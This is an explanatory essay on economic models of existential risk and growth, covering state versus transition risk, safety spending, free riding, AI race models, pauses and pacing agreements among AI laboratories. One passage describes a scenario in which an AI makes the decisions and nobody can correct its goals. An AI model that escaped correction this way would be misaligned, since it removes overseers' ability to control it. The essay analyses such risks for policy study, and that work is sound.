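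The condition that b exceeds a is less demanding than it may seem. World consumption is about $72.5 trillion a year, and at 2% growth technology doubles in 35 years. If consumption stayed at today's level, another $72.5 trillion a year would be available for safety by then. For the condition to hold, spending that money would have to reduce risk by more than 35 years of new inventions would increase it. Nobody has ever spent close to that much on safety, so it is too early to say confidently whether the condition holds.

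Trammell and Aschenbrenner set aside the case where b is no greater than a, because catastrophe is then unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero, however fast growth is. But growth still affects how long humanity lasts. If a is 2.5, b is 2 and people hold consumption at today's level, the hazard grows by 1% a year from 0.1%, and humanity has an even chance of lasting about 207 years. If technology stopped advancing instead, humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 693 years. In this case, people who care about the next few centuries have a strong reason to slow technological growth.

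### Where unused technology is harmless

The new formula fits climate change well under the three-question test applied earlier to each hazard, since a coal plant that nobody runs emits nothing. But climate change is the only hazard for which Thorstad accepts consumption as the driver.

Nuclear weapons fit less well. Knowing how to build them also does little harm if no one does, but the people who build bombs aren't trying to consume more. Carl Shulman made this point in 2019 in a comment on the draft that Aschenbrenner had posted under the username leopold. He argued that fear of falling behind a rival or being conquered can lead countries to spend on dangerous technology, however much they consume. The formula leaves out such spending because it divides output only between consumption and safety.

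For engineered pathogens, the assumption holds only if nobody uses the technology, and a ban can't guarantee that. Spending on monitoring, vaccines and equipment controls can still help, and b may well be greater than a for a long time. But it is much harder to believe that the hazard would approach zero if people gave up enough consumption, because the defences would have to stop every attempt to use the published methods.

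AI gives the assumption some support. In Gan's scenario, an AI laboratory's computing power quadruples every year. If the laboratory spends a year on safety before resuming its original research schedule, that schedule then takes an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and the rest can also go to safety. As in the formula, the laboratory becomes safer when its resources grow and its level of use stays fixed. A plan of this kind leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. These figures rest on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and the plan works only if safety research is productive enough, which nobody has measured.

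Gan's laboratory controls its systems until a catastrophe happens. In the gradual scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)*, by contrast, the AI makes the decisions and nobody can correct its goals, so no planner is left to choose x. A switch to safety decades after the technology, as in the simulation, would come too late.

Thorstad does not seem to have published a reply to the 2024 model. In an earlier comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he called the time of perils a strong claim, since few things in nature rise, soon drop almost to nothing and stay there forever. He thought most people would give it odds of less than one in a million without a reason to expect such a path. The new model supplies a reason, so those odds no longer apply directly. But that reason has to hold for a very long time. After 1,000 years of 2% growth, potential consumption is 485 million times today's, and the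 planner gives up more than 99.999% of it. The forecast assumes that the same two exponents still describe the danger in that world.

Some dangers may not last long enough for any of this to matter. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that superintelligent AI is a risk that humanity faces only once. If so, the danger comes from the advance to superintelligence itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this kind of danger with a different formula, in which the hazard depends on how fast technology advances.

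## Risk from the speed of development: transition risk and the safest growth rate, 2024–2025

In this formula the danger comes from introducing new technology, and the hazard vanishes when invention stops. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write it as

δ = δ̄ × A^a × Ȧ^ζ × x^b

A is still the level of technology, and x is the fraction of potential consumption that people consume. The new term is Ȧ, the speed at which technology advances. If each unit of A is one new technology, or one experiment, Ȧ is the number of experiments a year. The exponent a determines whether later experiments are more dangerous than earlier ones. Setting ζ (zeta) to zero recovers the main model, in which speed doesn't matter.

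### Ten experiments

ζ measures what happens to the danger when several experiments run at the same time. Suppose that the world will carry out ten equally risky experiments and that a year with one experiment has a hazard of 1%. The table gives the chance that the ten together cause a catastrophe when nobody spends anything on safety.

| Experiments a year | Years needed | ζ = 0.5 | ζ = 1 | ζ = 1.5 |
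|---|---|---|---|---|
| One every two years | 20 | 13.2% | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| 1 | 10 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 5 | 6.8% | 9.5% | 13.2% |
| 10 | 1 | 3.1% | 9.5% | 27.1% |

The effect of speed on cumulative risk depends on ζ, which nobody has estimated. When ζ is 1, an experiment's risk doesn't depend on what else is running, so speed has no effect. When ζ is below 1, experiments are safer together than in sequence, so speeding up lowers cumulative risk. This could happen if the main danger were a leak from a building they all share. When ζ is above 1, experiments make one another more dangerous, perhaps because the same few inspectors have to watch all of them, so speeding up raises cumulative risk.

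Popular accounts of the paper tend to miss the distinction between state risk and transition risk. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter *Faster, please!*, argues that if safe AI takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty reduces the total time exposed to the risk. That is correct for state risk, where at a hazard of 0.5% a year the cumulative risk falls from 0.1 to 0.025. But if the danger comes from the steps themselves and ζ is 1, the ten steps are as dangerous in five years as in twenty.

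Jones's Russian roulette model is the special case with ζ = 1 and a = −1, where every 1% improvement in technology carries the same risk. That case cannot explain a rise in the hazard over the past century. If technology has grown at a steady percentage rate, such a rise would require each 1% improvement to have become more dangerous, which means a + ζ > 0.

### What a planner changes

The forecast of falling risk barely changes when risk depends on the speed of technological development. When technology grows at a constant percentage rate, its speed, Ȧ, is proportional to its level, A, so A^a × Ȧ^ζ is proportional to A^(a+ζ). The planner's problem is then the same as in the main model, with a + ζ in place of a, and the condition for survival becomes b > a + ζ. With a at 0, ζ at 1 and the constant rescaled, the simulation produces the same rise and fall in the hazard and the same chance of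 survival as before.

The change of driver does affect what happens when growth speeds up. Suppose that ζ is 1, γ is 1.5 and b is 2, that the planner is already spending on safety, and that progress briefly doubles in speed. If the planner did not respond, the yearly hazard would double. But the planner has more reason to spend on safety and cuts consumption by 24%, so the hazard rises by only 15%. Because the world also passes through that range of technology levels in half the time, the total risk over the range falls by 43%.

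More generally, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk after safety spending has begun if

ζ < 1 + b ÷ (γ − 1)

With b at 2, the limit is 5 when γ is 1.5, 3 when γ is 2, and 2 when γ is 3. Surprisingly, a stronger wealth effect makes acceleration less safe, because at a high γ people feel each further cut in consumption more sharply, so the planner responds to extra danger with only a small cut. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that γ is usually estimated at 2 or less. For those values, the inequality always holds when a is −1 or above, because the condition for survival already keeps ζ below b + 1.

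Before safety spending begins, though, the limit on ζ is still 1. On the simulated path, this spending does not begin for another 25 years, so a planner's response would not make faster growth safe now if ζ is above 1.

The inequality applies only to brief accelerations. A longer acceleration also changes the value of the future, and under transition risk it may lower that value, because faster progress brings danger immediately and higher consumption only later.

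### Safeguards that cover many experiments

Much of the reduction in risk comes from the formula's assumption that consumption given up in one period protects against every experiment run in that period. Halving the risk of each of two experiments means giving up consumption in two periods if they run one after the other, but in only one if they run together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the formula overemphasises this saving. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases does protect against every biological experiment under way, but safety equipment has to be bought for each laboratory.

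Suppose a planner spends a tenth of output on safety equipment for one experiment, the risk is inversely proportional to that spending, and γ is 1.5. Now suppose two experiments run at once for half as long, each with its own safety equipment. Because each further cut in consumption hurts more, the planner less than doubles the safety budget. If the value of the future stays the same, spending per experiment falls by about 7% and each experiment becomes about 8% more dangerous. Doubling the speed therefore raises the risk with separate safeguards, whereas it cut the risk by 43% with shared ones, even though ζ is 1 in both cases.

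Research on AI safety may be closer to the wastewater example, because a method for checking one system can often be used on others. The secure rooms and trained staff needed to handle a dangerous virus are closer to the other example.

### Slowing down is not a mild form of stopping

If all risk is transitional, the safest path is to stop inventing altogether. In the example of ten experiments, a world that stops after three faces a cumulative risk of 0.03 and no further risk. If it only halves its pace, it still carries out all ten. At ζ = 1, slowing down leaves the long-run risk unchanged, and at ζ = 0.5 it raises the chance of catastrophe from 9.5% to 13.2%. People who want to stop but can't may therefore be safer developing technology faster.

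If the hazard depends only on the percentage growth rate of technology, and growth keeps slowing forever, humanity's chance of permanent survival depends on ζ. With a constant number of scientists, the 2019 equation for new ideas implies that growth eventually slows in inverse proportion to time. If ζ is 1, the hazard then falls like 1/t, which is too slow for permanent survival. If ζ is 2, it falls like 1/t², and humanity would have a 90% chance of never destroying itself if the hazard started at 0.1% a year and the growth rate halved over the first century.

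In that case, risk falls without a planner, a wealth effect or safety spending. The main 2024 model implies nearly the opposite policy, because in that model catastrophe is certain if growth slows too much.

### The safest growth rate

Stopping technological development completely would be safe only if the world were already safe. Existing warheads and published methods for making viruses would remain after research ended, so the real hazard probably includes risk from existing technology as well as from developing more. In December 2025 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab published a new version of *Existential Risk and Growth* that considers both. In the abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that the existing literature on the trade-off between growth and risk studies settings where stagnation is perfectly safe. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is "typically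 positive and may easily be high".

A passage from the paper, quoted in the business newsletter article 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), explains why. Faster growth lowers state risk by shortening the time spent in dangerous states. Running experiments sooner doesn't change transition risk if the hazard rises in proportion to the number of experiments under way, but it raises transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally (ζ above 1). Only in the second case can there be a finite safest growth rate, beyond which going faster does more harm than good. That rate is still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

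The numbers in the next table are invented for illustration. The world has ten steps to take and is safe afterwards. Until then, state risk adds 0.4% a year, and a step taken alone in one year adds 0.1%. The last two columns show cumulative risk from both sources.

| Steps a year | State risk | Total, ζ = 1 | Total, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.085 |
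| 1 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.104 |

Faster development is always safer at ζ = 1, but at ζ = 2 the safest pace is two steps a year. A world developing more slowly than that could have more consumption and less cumulative risk by speeding up, which is the basis for the abstract's claim that there is no trade-off between the two below the safest rate. 2PM concludes that slowing technological progress usually makes the collapse of civilisation more likely, but this holds only for a world below the safest rate.

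Stopping is still safer for a while. In the table's example, a halted world takes ten years to accumulate as much risk as one that takes two steps a year and finishes in five years.

The finding that the safest growth rate is positive is weak by itself, because that rate could be tiny. The safest rate depends on how dangerous the present world is compared with the inventions to come, which Rice and Trammell disagreed about in 2020. If Trammell's guess is read as 0.8% state risk and 0.2% transition risk over a century of progress at today's pace, and ζ is 2, the safest course is to complete that century of progress in 50 years.

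Now suppose that state risk is 1% a century, within the range Rice gave, and that a century of new inventions carries a transition risk of 15%, roughly in line with Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies. The safest course is then to spread the same progress over about 390 years, which halves cumulative risk from 0.16 to a little under 0.08. Under the same formula, the safest speed is about a quarter of the original here, compared with twice the original in the previous case.

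These comparisons assume that the world eventually becomes safe. If some state risk remained forever, cumulative risk would be infinite at every growth rate, so none would be safest. The 2025 argument therefore concerns how fast to grow if safety is achievable, and doesn't replace the wealth effect or better technology as a reason to expect risk to fall.

### What people learn by waiting

In the 2024 formula, an experiment is equally dangerous whether people have had ten years or ten days to study the previous one. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a firm scaling up a technology that may turn out to be good or harmful. The firm learns both by scaling up and by waiting, because some side effects take time to appear. Scaling up can't be reversed, so a firm that goes slowly keeps the option of holding back if bad news arrives.

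They ask how a regulator should act when it doesn't know what the firm learns privately or how far the firm's interests differ from society's. The rule that does best in the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale up in each period and changes as the regulator learns more. It is also the only such rule that a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. A simple tax can't guarantee as good an outcome. The firm may go slower than the limit, but society loses nothing when it does, because the firm slows down only to keep its options open.

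Koh and Sanguanmoo rank policies by social welfare, and their model has no hazard rate, so it can't be used to estimate how much slowing down would reduce the risk of extinction. They do identify a benefit of slowing down that the ten-experiment table leaves out. If the first experiment would reveal that the second is dangerous, running them in sequence lets people cancel the second, so speed matters even when the experiments' risks are independent. They also note that waiting allows time to build defences, and that harms are harder to repair once a technology is widely used.

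Gan estimates that benefit for AI. Transition risk in this model doesn't depend on speed (ζ = 1), so without safety research a slower path would only add state risk. With safety research, a pause can reduce total risk. At full speed, the cumulative hazard over the 18 months in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts is 1.39, or a 75% chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.018 of state risk, but safety research during the pause cuts the later hazard by 64%, for a total of 0.51, or a 40% chance of catastrophe.

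Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match the AI Futures Project's figure of 40%, so that figure is not a finding. But the first month of the pause would be worthwhile even if a month of research removed only 0.17% of the later hazard, about a fiftieth of the 8.3% that Gan uses.

An early pause adds little risk because the system that keeps running is still weak. Just before the end of the 18 months, running the strongest system would carry a hazard of about 0.6 a month, or a 45% chance of catastrophe in a single month, before counting any safety research done in that month. Pausing then would be very dangerous, at least if the system stayed in use.

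### AI as a single trial

Gan's baseline assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts, for example because a system that is still under control can help to align its successors. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, the critique of Thorstad discussed earlier, similarly argues that humanity faces the risk from superintelligent AI only once. On this view, people build a system far more capable than themselves, and it either destroys them or doesn't. Thorstad's calculations with a constant risk per century would then overstate the later danger to a civilisation that survived.

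This would make risk fall after the trial, but perhaps not by much. If the AI risk disappeared and the other risks stayed at Ord's estimates, humanity would still face a risk of about 9% a century and would last about ten more centuries on average. In Thorstad's table, reducing risk today has large value only if later risk is around 0.1% a century or less. A single trial therefore creates a time of perils with such low risk afterwards only if something also removes the other dangers. Many people expect a well-aligned superintelligence to do that, but this is a separate claim about what such a system could and would do.

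There may also be more than one trial, because several companies and governments are building advanced AI and each has reason to replace its systems with stronger ones. Permanent survival is still possible if people learn enough from each trial. If every new generation carried an independent 10% risk, the chance of surviving ten generations would be 35%. If the risk started at 10% and halved with each generation, because each system helped to make the next one safe, the chance of surviving all of them, however many there were, would be about 81%.

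AI might also add a state risk, since systems in use can fail, or people can misuse them, long after the first dangerous one was built. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel of experts seems to expect something like this. Its median forecasts for rapid progress imply an AI catastrophe risk of roughly 0.2% a year between 2030 and 2050 and 0.1% a year over the following half-century. If AI were a single trial around 2030, almost all the risk should come early. However, the experts may be unsure when the decisive system will arrive, which would spread a one-time risk over many years. The halving after 2050 is consistent with both explanations.

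Growth can still affect the risk from a single trial by changing how much people are willing to spend on preparing for it. With the values in the 2024 simulation, a planner who faced one year with a 10% hazard would give up more than three-quarters of that year's consumption to cut the risk to about 0.5%. If the trial came 25 years later, the richer planner would cut it to about 0.4%. If surviving the trial would also end the other dangers, waiting would increase total risk, because those dangers add up to about 3.5% over the 25 years.

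Such a steep reduction within a year depends on the formula's assumption that safety spending works immediately and very well. In Jones's baseline case, ten years of heavy spending removes only about a third of the risk. Safety research that finishes after the trial cannot lower the trial's risk, so the slow decline in risk that economic growth produces on the simulated path would come too late for this hazard.

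## When safety policy falls short: public goods, races and selective slowing

A planner who gives up three-quarters of a year's consumption to survive a dangerous year is an idealisation. No government has made a sacrifice on that scale to prevent extinction, and the world has nearly 200 governments rather than one planner. Unless new technology makes the world safer on its own, the forecasts of falling risk depend on somebody buying enough safety. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner still attribute the Kuznets curve to a planner's growing willingness to pay for safety.

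### A planner would own no nuclear weapons

In a 2019 comment on Aschenbrenner's draft, Carl Shulman objected that the model assumed away nearly all of the problem, because it treats safety as a choice that the whole world makes together by weighing consumption against danger. By the same reasoning, he argued, a planner acting for all humanity would spend nothing on detonating nuclear bombs in wars, so there would be no arsenals. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, the planner would also have paid for enough disease surveillance, protective equipment and research to stop covid-19. Funding for renewable energy research and AI safety would be far higher, and no company would risk everybody's lives to keep up with a rival.

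Shulman gave two reasons why the real world looks different. The first is that a country that pays for safety gets only a small part of the benefit, because even the largest has a small fraction of the world's people. Politicians, voters and donors each get a smaller part still. The second is conflict between rivals. Shulman argued that if people solved both problems, the world could combine very low existential risk with high consumption.

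Public goods problems and races also weaken the wealth effect. As people get richer, they value their own survival more, but that gives them no reason to pay for everyone else's or to trust a rival.

Commenters on the draft that leopold posted raised similar worries. One was less concerned about underspending than about competition between states. Trammell suggested extending the work by comparing the benefit of faster growth with that of better international coordination on safety. The 2024 paper keeps a single planner, but its equations allow a rough comparison.

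### Many governments instead of one

A standard economic argument supports Thorstad's doubt that real governments would act like the planner. Protection against extinction is a public good, which benefits everybody regardless of who pays for it, so each country has a reason to let others pay.

Suppose that the world consists of N equal countries, that each contributes an equal part of the hazard, and that each government counts only its own citizens' losses. A government then gives safety one Nth of the weight that a world planner would. In the 2024 formula, the hazard after safety spending begins becomes

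δ = N × C^(1−γ) ÷ (b × v)

The table applies this to the values in the 2024 simulation. The calculation is approximate, and only the first row comes from the paper.

| Countries acting separately | Years until safety spending begins | Peak yearly hazard | Chance of permanent survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0.18% | 65% |
| 2 | 47 | 0.28% | 50% |
| 5 | 79 | 0.53% | 26% |
| 10 | 105 | 0.88% | 11% |
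| 25 | 144 | 1.9% | 1% |

In every row the hazard eventually falls by 0.4% a year, because the wealth effect still works inside each country. Free riding therefore leaves survival possible but much less likely. It also makes coordination far more valuable than growth. With ten countries, a ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of survival by about a tenth of a percentage point. If the same ten countries formed five blocs, the chance of survival would more than double.

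Another commenter asked Aschenbrenner whether, given the public good problem, investing in safety would do more good than speeding up growth. He replied that this could well be true, but that safety spending might help only for a while, whereas even a year of slightly faster growth leaves people richer and more willing to pay for safety from then on.

### Why the driver matters

Whether consumption or technology drives the risk affects how much harm incomplete cooperation does. If nine of ten equal countries halve their carbon emissions, world emissions fall by 45%. If nine of the ten ban a dangerous line of research, and the rate of discovery is proportional to the number of researchers, the tenth country still makes the same discoveries but takes ten times as long. Once it publishes them, they are available everywhere. The ban therefore only delays the discoveries, which is useful only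 if somebody uses the time to prepare.

Acting late also costs more when technology drives the risk, because a government can cut consumption back but can't withdraw dangerous knowledge.

A society that never changes its priorities fares better if technology drives the risk than if consumption does. In the illustrative case with technology as the driver, a society that keeps its safety share constant still becomes safer as long as its population keeps growing. But governments that compete over dangerous technology may let their safety share fall.

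### What governments spend

The gap between actual and sensible spending is easier to estimate for one country than for the world. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ask what the United States would spend if it applied the cost-benefit test that its agencies already use for road safety and pollution rules. They consider catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, a wider category than existential catastrophes.

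They start from Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics over the next hundred years, and add his 5% for a full-scale nuclear war, though most such wars would not be existential catastrophes. Together these give about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

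The $400 billion package that Trammell and Aschenbrenner used to estimate b includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley expect it to lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The conservative version of their calculation goes like this:

- A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so a cut of 0.1 points saves about 181,500 of 330 million American lives on average.
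- At $7 million a life, the lowest figure that the Department of Transportation uses, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. A cut of that size would bring a benefit of about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost, using the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate.

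The package would cost up to $40 billion a year. The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, much of it poorly suited to the worst threats, and Shulman and Thornley estimate that spending to reduce catastrophic risk from AI is under $100 million a year. The AI figure is based on an estimate for 2020 and is probably out of date.

The assumed reduction in risk is the weakest number. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds like this one, and to accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. If the true effect were a tenth of what they assume, the conservative version would fail the test, with $65 billion of benefits for $400 billion of costs. Their preferred version would still pass, with benefits about twice the cost.

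One of their arguments does not depend on forecasts of unprecedented disasters. Economists have estimated that covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If pandemics that bad occur about once a century, lowering the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures in the package would cost. Yet funding barely rose after covid-19, and Congress cut $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention from the bill that became the Inflation Reduction Act.

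All these benefits go to Americans, and about 80% of the life-years saved belong to Americans alive today. Free riding between countries can't explain why the United States doesn't buy the package, since it would be worthwhile even if no other country contributed. Shulman and Thornley point instead to incentives within the country. Most people would benefit from a safer world, but hardly anybody gains personally by working for one, and few voters reward politicians for preventing disasters. So the richest large economy spends less on safety than even a selfish national planner would, and less than the table of separate countries assumes.

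Coordination would still make more measures worthwhile. On the conservative figures, a measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but it could be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

### When a shortfall overturns the forecast

Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that their policy results assume optimal policy, and they cite Shulman and Thornley's view that actual policy is far from optimal. They reply that technological progress still leads governments to regulate strictly sooner, provided that governments eventually weigh the value of consumption against the value of safety. Slowing technology would lower cumulative risk only if there were "a policy failure severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefit of earlier regulation.

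In July 2024, The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Benzell's (2024) *Evaluation 1* and Bournakis's (2024) *Evaluation 2*, along with Manheim, Bournakis and colleagues' (2024) *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*. The economics catalogue RePEc also lists a response from Aschenbrenner and Trammell. The evaluations are of an earlier version of the paper than the one from December 2024.

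The 2024 paper contains an example of a failure that is bad enough. The hazard is

δ = (1 + t)^k × (1 + t)^(−2)

The first part is technology, which always adds danger and grows faster when k is larger. The second is a set of safety measures that improve on a fixed schedule, however fast technology grows. Cumulative risk is 1 ÷ (1 − k) if k is below 1, and infinite otherwise.

With k at 0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of permanent survival is e^(−2), about 14%. If technology accelerates and k rises to 1.5, the chance is zero, because the hazard then falls only about as fast as 1/√t. If the unit of time is 1,000 years, the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and the gap in survival chances widens slowly. After 1,000 years, the chance of having survived is 56% in the slower world and 44% in the faster one. After 9,000 years, the chances are 25% and 1%.

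Real policy probably lies between a fixed schedule and the planner's full response. To see where the result changes, suppose each 1% improvement in technology also prompts extra safety measures that lower the hazard by m%. The next table gives the chance of permanent survival.

| m | Slower technology (k = 0.5) | Faster technology (k = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | zero |
| 0.5 | 26% | 2% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% |
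| 1.5 | 45% | 56% |

When m is 1, the extra safety exactly cancels the extra danger, so acceleration does harm below that value and good above it. In the 2024 simulation, the planner's long-run response is equivalent to an m of 1.2, not far above the threshold. Each time technology doubles, the planner lets consumption rise by 32% and the hazard falls by 13%. If people insisted on 41% more consumption per doubling, the hazard would never fall, and if they insisted on 50% more, it would rise by 12.5% per doubling.

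A policy failure therefore has to last to keep the hazard from falling, but it needn't be severe. Governments that always undervalue safety by the same factor, as in the table of separate countries, can still bring the hazard down. But they can't do so if they respond slightly too weakly to every new advance, even if they spend a lot on safety at first.

Some safety measures may well take time however fast the economy grows. In the 2019 discussion, Rice passed on two such arguments about AI. Wei Dai had argued that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and receives less effort, so slower growth leaves more time to work on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had argued that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people and benefits more from extra computing power. Holness-Tofts replied that the resources devoted to safety matter more than the time available, so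 a poor and reckless society would gain little from a delay. All three points can be partly right, because a research problem can need both money and time.

### Racing at a loss

Safety that follows a fixed schedule at least keeps improving, but developers in a race may cut safety to gain speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays arrival.

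When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and the AI that eventually arrives is more likely to cause a catastrophe. If the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Five companies could compete for a prize worth 100, and each would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, whether or not it took part. If one stays out, the other four race anyway and bring a 20% chance of catastrophe, so it expects to lose 200. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 21%, but it has a one-in-five chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. It expects to lose 210 and gain about 16, for a net loss of 194. Joining is therefore better than staying out, although all five would be better off if nobody raced. In UChicago Harris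 (2026), an article from the university of two of the economists, Dziuda similarly explains that a catastrophe harms the companies that stay out too, so they may as well try to win.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each company more resources always speeds up AI's arrival, but that the effect on the chance of catastrophe depends on how many companies are racing. Below the critical number, extra resources can fund more safety and lower the chance of catastrophe, while above it they raise that chance. This directly challenges the wealth effect in the growth models, where a richer world always spends more on safety. However, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model AI as a single event, with no long-run hazard path to compare with those in the growth models.

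*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which companies invest as fast as they can despite expecting to lose. It proposes making developers legally liable for harm caused by AI failures. The same faults could cause moderate disasters and extinction, so the prospect of paying for moderate disasters would deter companies from risking either, whereas liability for extinction alone could hardly work because nobody would be left to sue.

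*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether the race between states is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that states overestimate what they would win, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race as well. If a state can slow its rival by slowing down itself, racing is no longer clearly the best choice. But both sides would have to believe this, and a government that wrongly thinks racing is its best choice will still race.

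### Slowing some technologies and speeding others

A tax on harmful consumption is an obvious remedy if consumption drives the risk, but if technology drives it, a general tax does little and it makes more sense to choose between technologies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous fields and speeding up protective ones so that the defences arrive first.

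Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results don't count against selective slowing, since they cover only a balanced acceleration. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that supporting vaccines while discouraging methods for engineering pathogens may lower the risk of pandemics more than any change in the overall pace of research. They also say that their argument gives no reason to oppose regulating the use of dangerous technology, and they recommend well-targeted measures that do little to slow general progress.

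Replacing consumption with technology in the 2019 formula gives a rough size for the effect. The table uses the illustrative values (ε = 0.4, β = 0.3, α = 1 and population growth of 1%) with fixed shares of workers. The last column assumes a hazard of 0.1% today and growth rates that last forever.

| Yearly growth of dangerous ideas | Yearly growth of safety ideas | Yearly change in the hazard | Chance of permanent survival |
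|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | −0.2% | 61% |
| 2% | 2% | −0.1% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | −0.25% | 67% |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | −0.55% | 83% |
| 1.5% | 0.5% | +0.15% | zero |

Changing the mix of the two kinds of ideas matters much more than changing how fast both grow. Doubling the growth of both lowers the chance of survival, because part of the improvement in safety comes from workforce growth, which stays on a fixed schedule when research speeds up.

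It is hard to tell protective fields from dangerous ones. Monitoring wastewater for pathogens is clearly protective, but the same laboratory methods can serve both vaccine makers and terrorists, and Thorstad's example of asteroid deflection shows that a defence can become a weapon. Some defences also can't be developed until the technology they defend against exists. Selective slowing is therefore easiest where the dangerous step is distinct, expensive and visible.

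Selective slowing also needs somebody to enforce it. A country that restrains a dangerous field alone may only move the research elsewhere, but it can speed up a protective field without anyone's permission. Speeding up protective fields is therefore much less vulnerable to races than slowing dangerous ones.

### Proposals to pace AI

AI developers themselves have begun to discuss slowing down. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In late November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Anthropic's Kaplan offered to collaborate but argued that pretraining loss,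 which is close to the measure OpenAI had suggested, is easy to game.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates what a binding limit could achieve. In the model, three laboratories race through the same stage of AI development as in Gan's calculations of a pause, and each chooses how much of its computing power to use to make AI more capable.

| | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
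|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, with a quarter of computing power reserved for safety | – | 54% |
| One common rule on research | 69 months | 4% |

The slower path takes 51 months longer. If all other dangers pose a combined risk of 0.1% a year, the delay would add about 0.4 percentage points of risk, which is tiny compared with the reduction from 75% to 4%.

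The laboratories go faster than the common rule because each counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, and each wants to win customers and investment by arriving first. When the racers devote half their computing power to capability research, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. If the prize didn't matter, a laboratory would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.0075, so Gan attributes most of the haste to the prize. That conclusion depends partly on Gan's choice of a contest strength that would make laboratories race at the pace in the AI Futures Project's scenario. No contest strength fits a racing period shorter than about 13 months.

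In this model the White House accord doesn't slow the race, because each laboratory gains as much from speed as before. One laboratory's restraint also achieves much less than a common rule, since its rivals slow down only partly. The economists quoted by UChicago Harris are more hopeful and expect that a company that credibly commits to caution will make its competitors more cautious too. Both models imply that industry-wide rules work better, which may be why some companies ask for them.

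Gan finds one other way to reach the coordinated pace, which is for every laboratory to publish its capability findings immediately. No laboratory could then get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its own research added. But publication would also give the findings to rivals abroad and to anyone who wanted to misuse them, which could be worse than the race when the danger comes from what people know.
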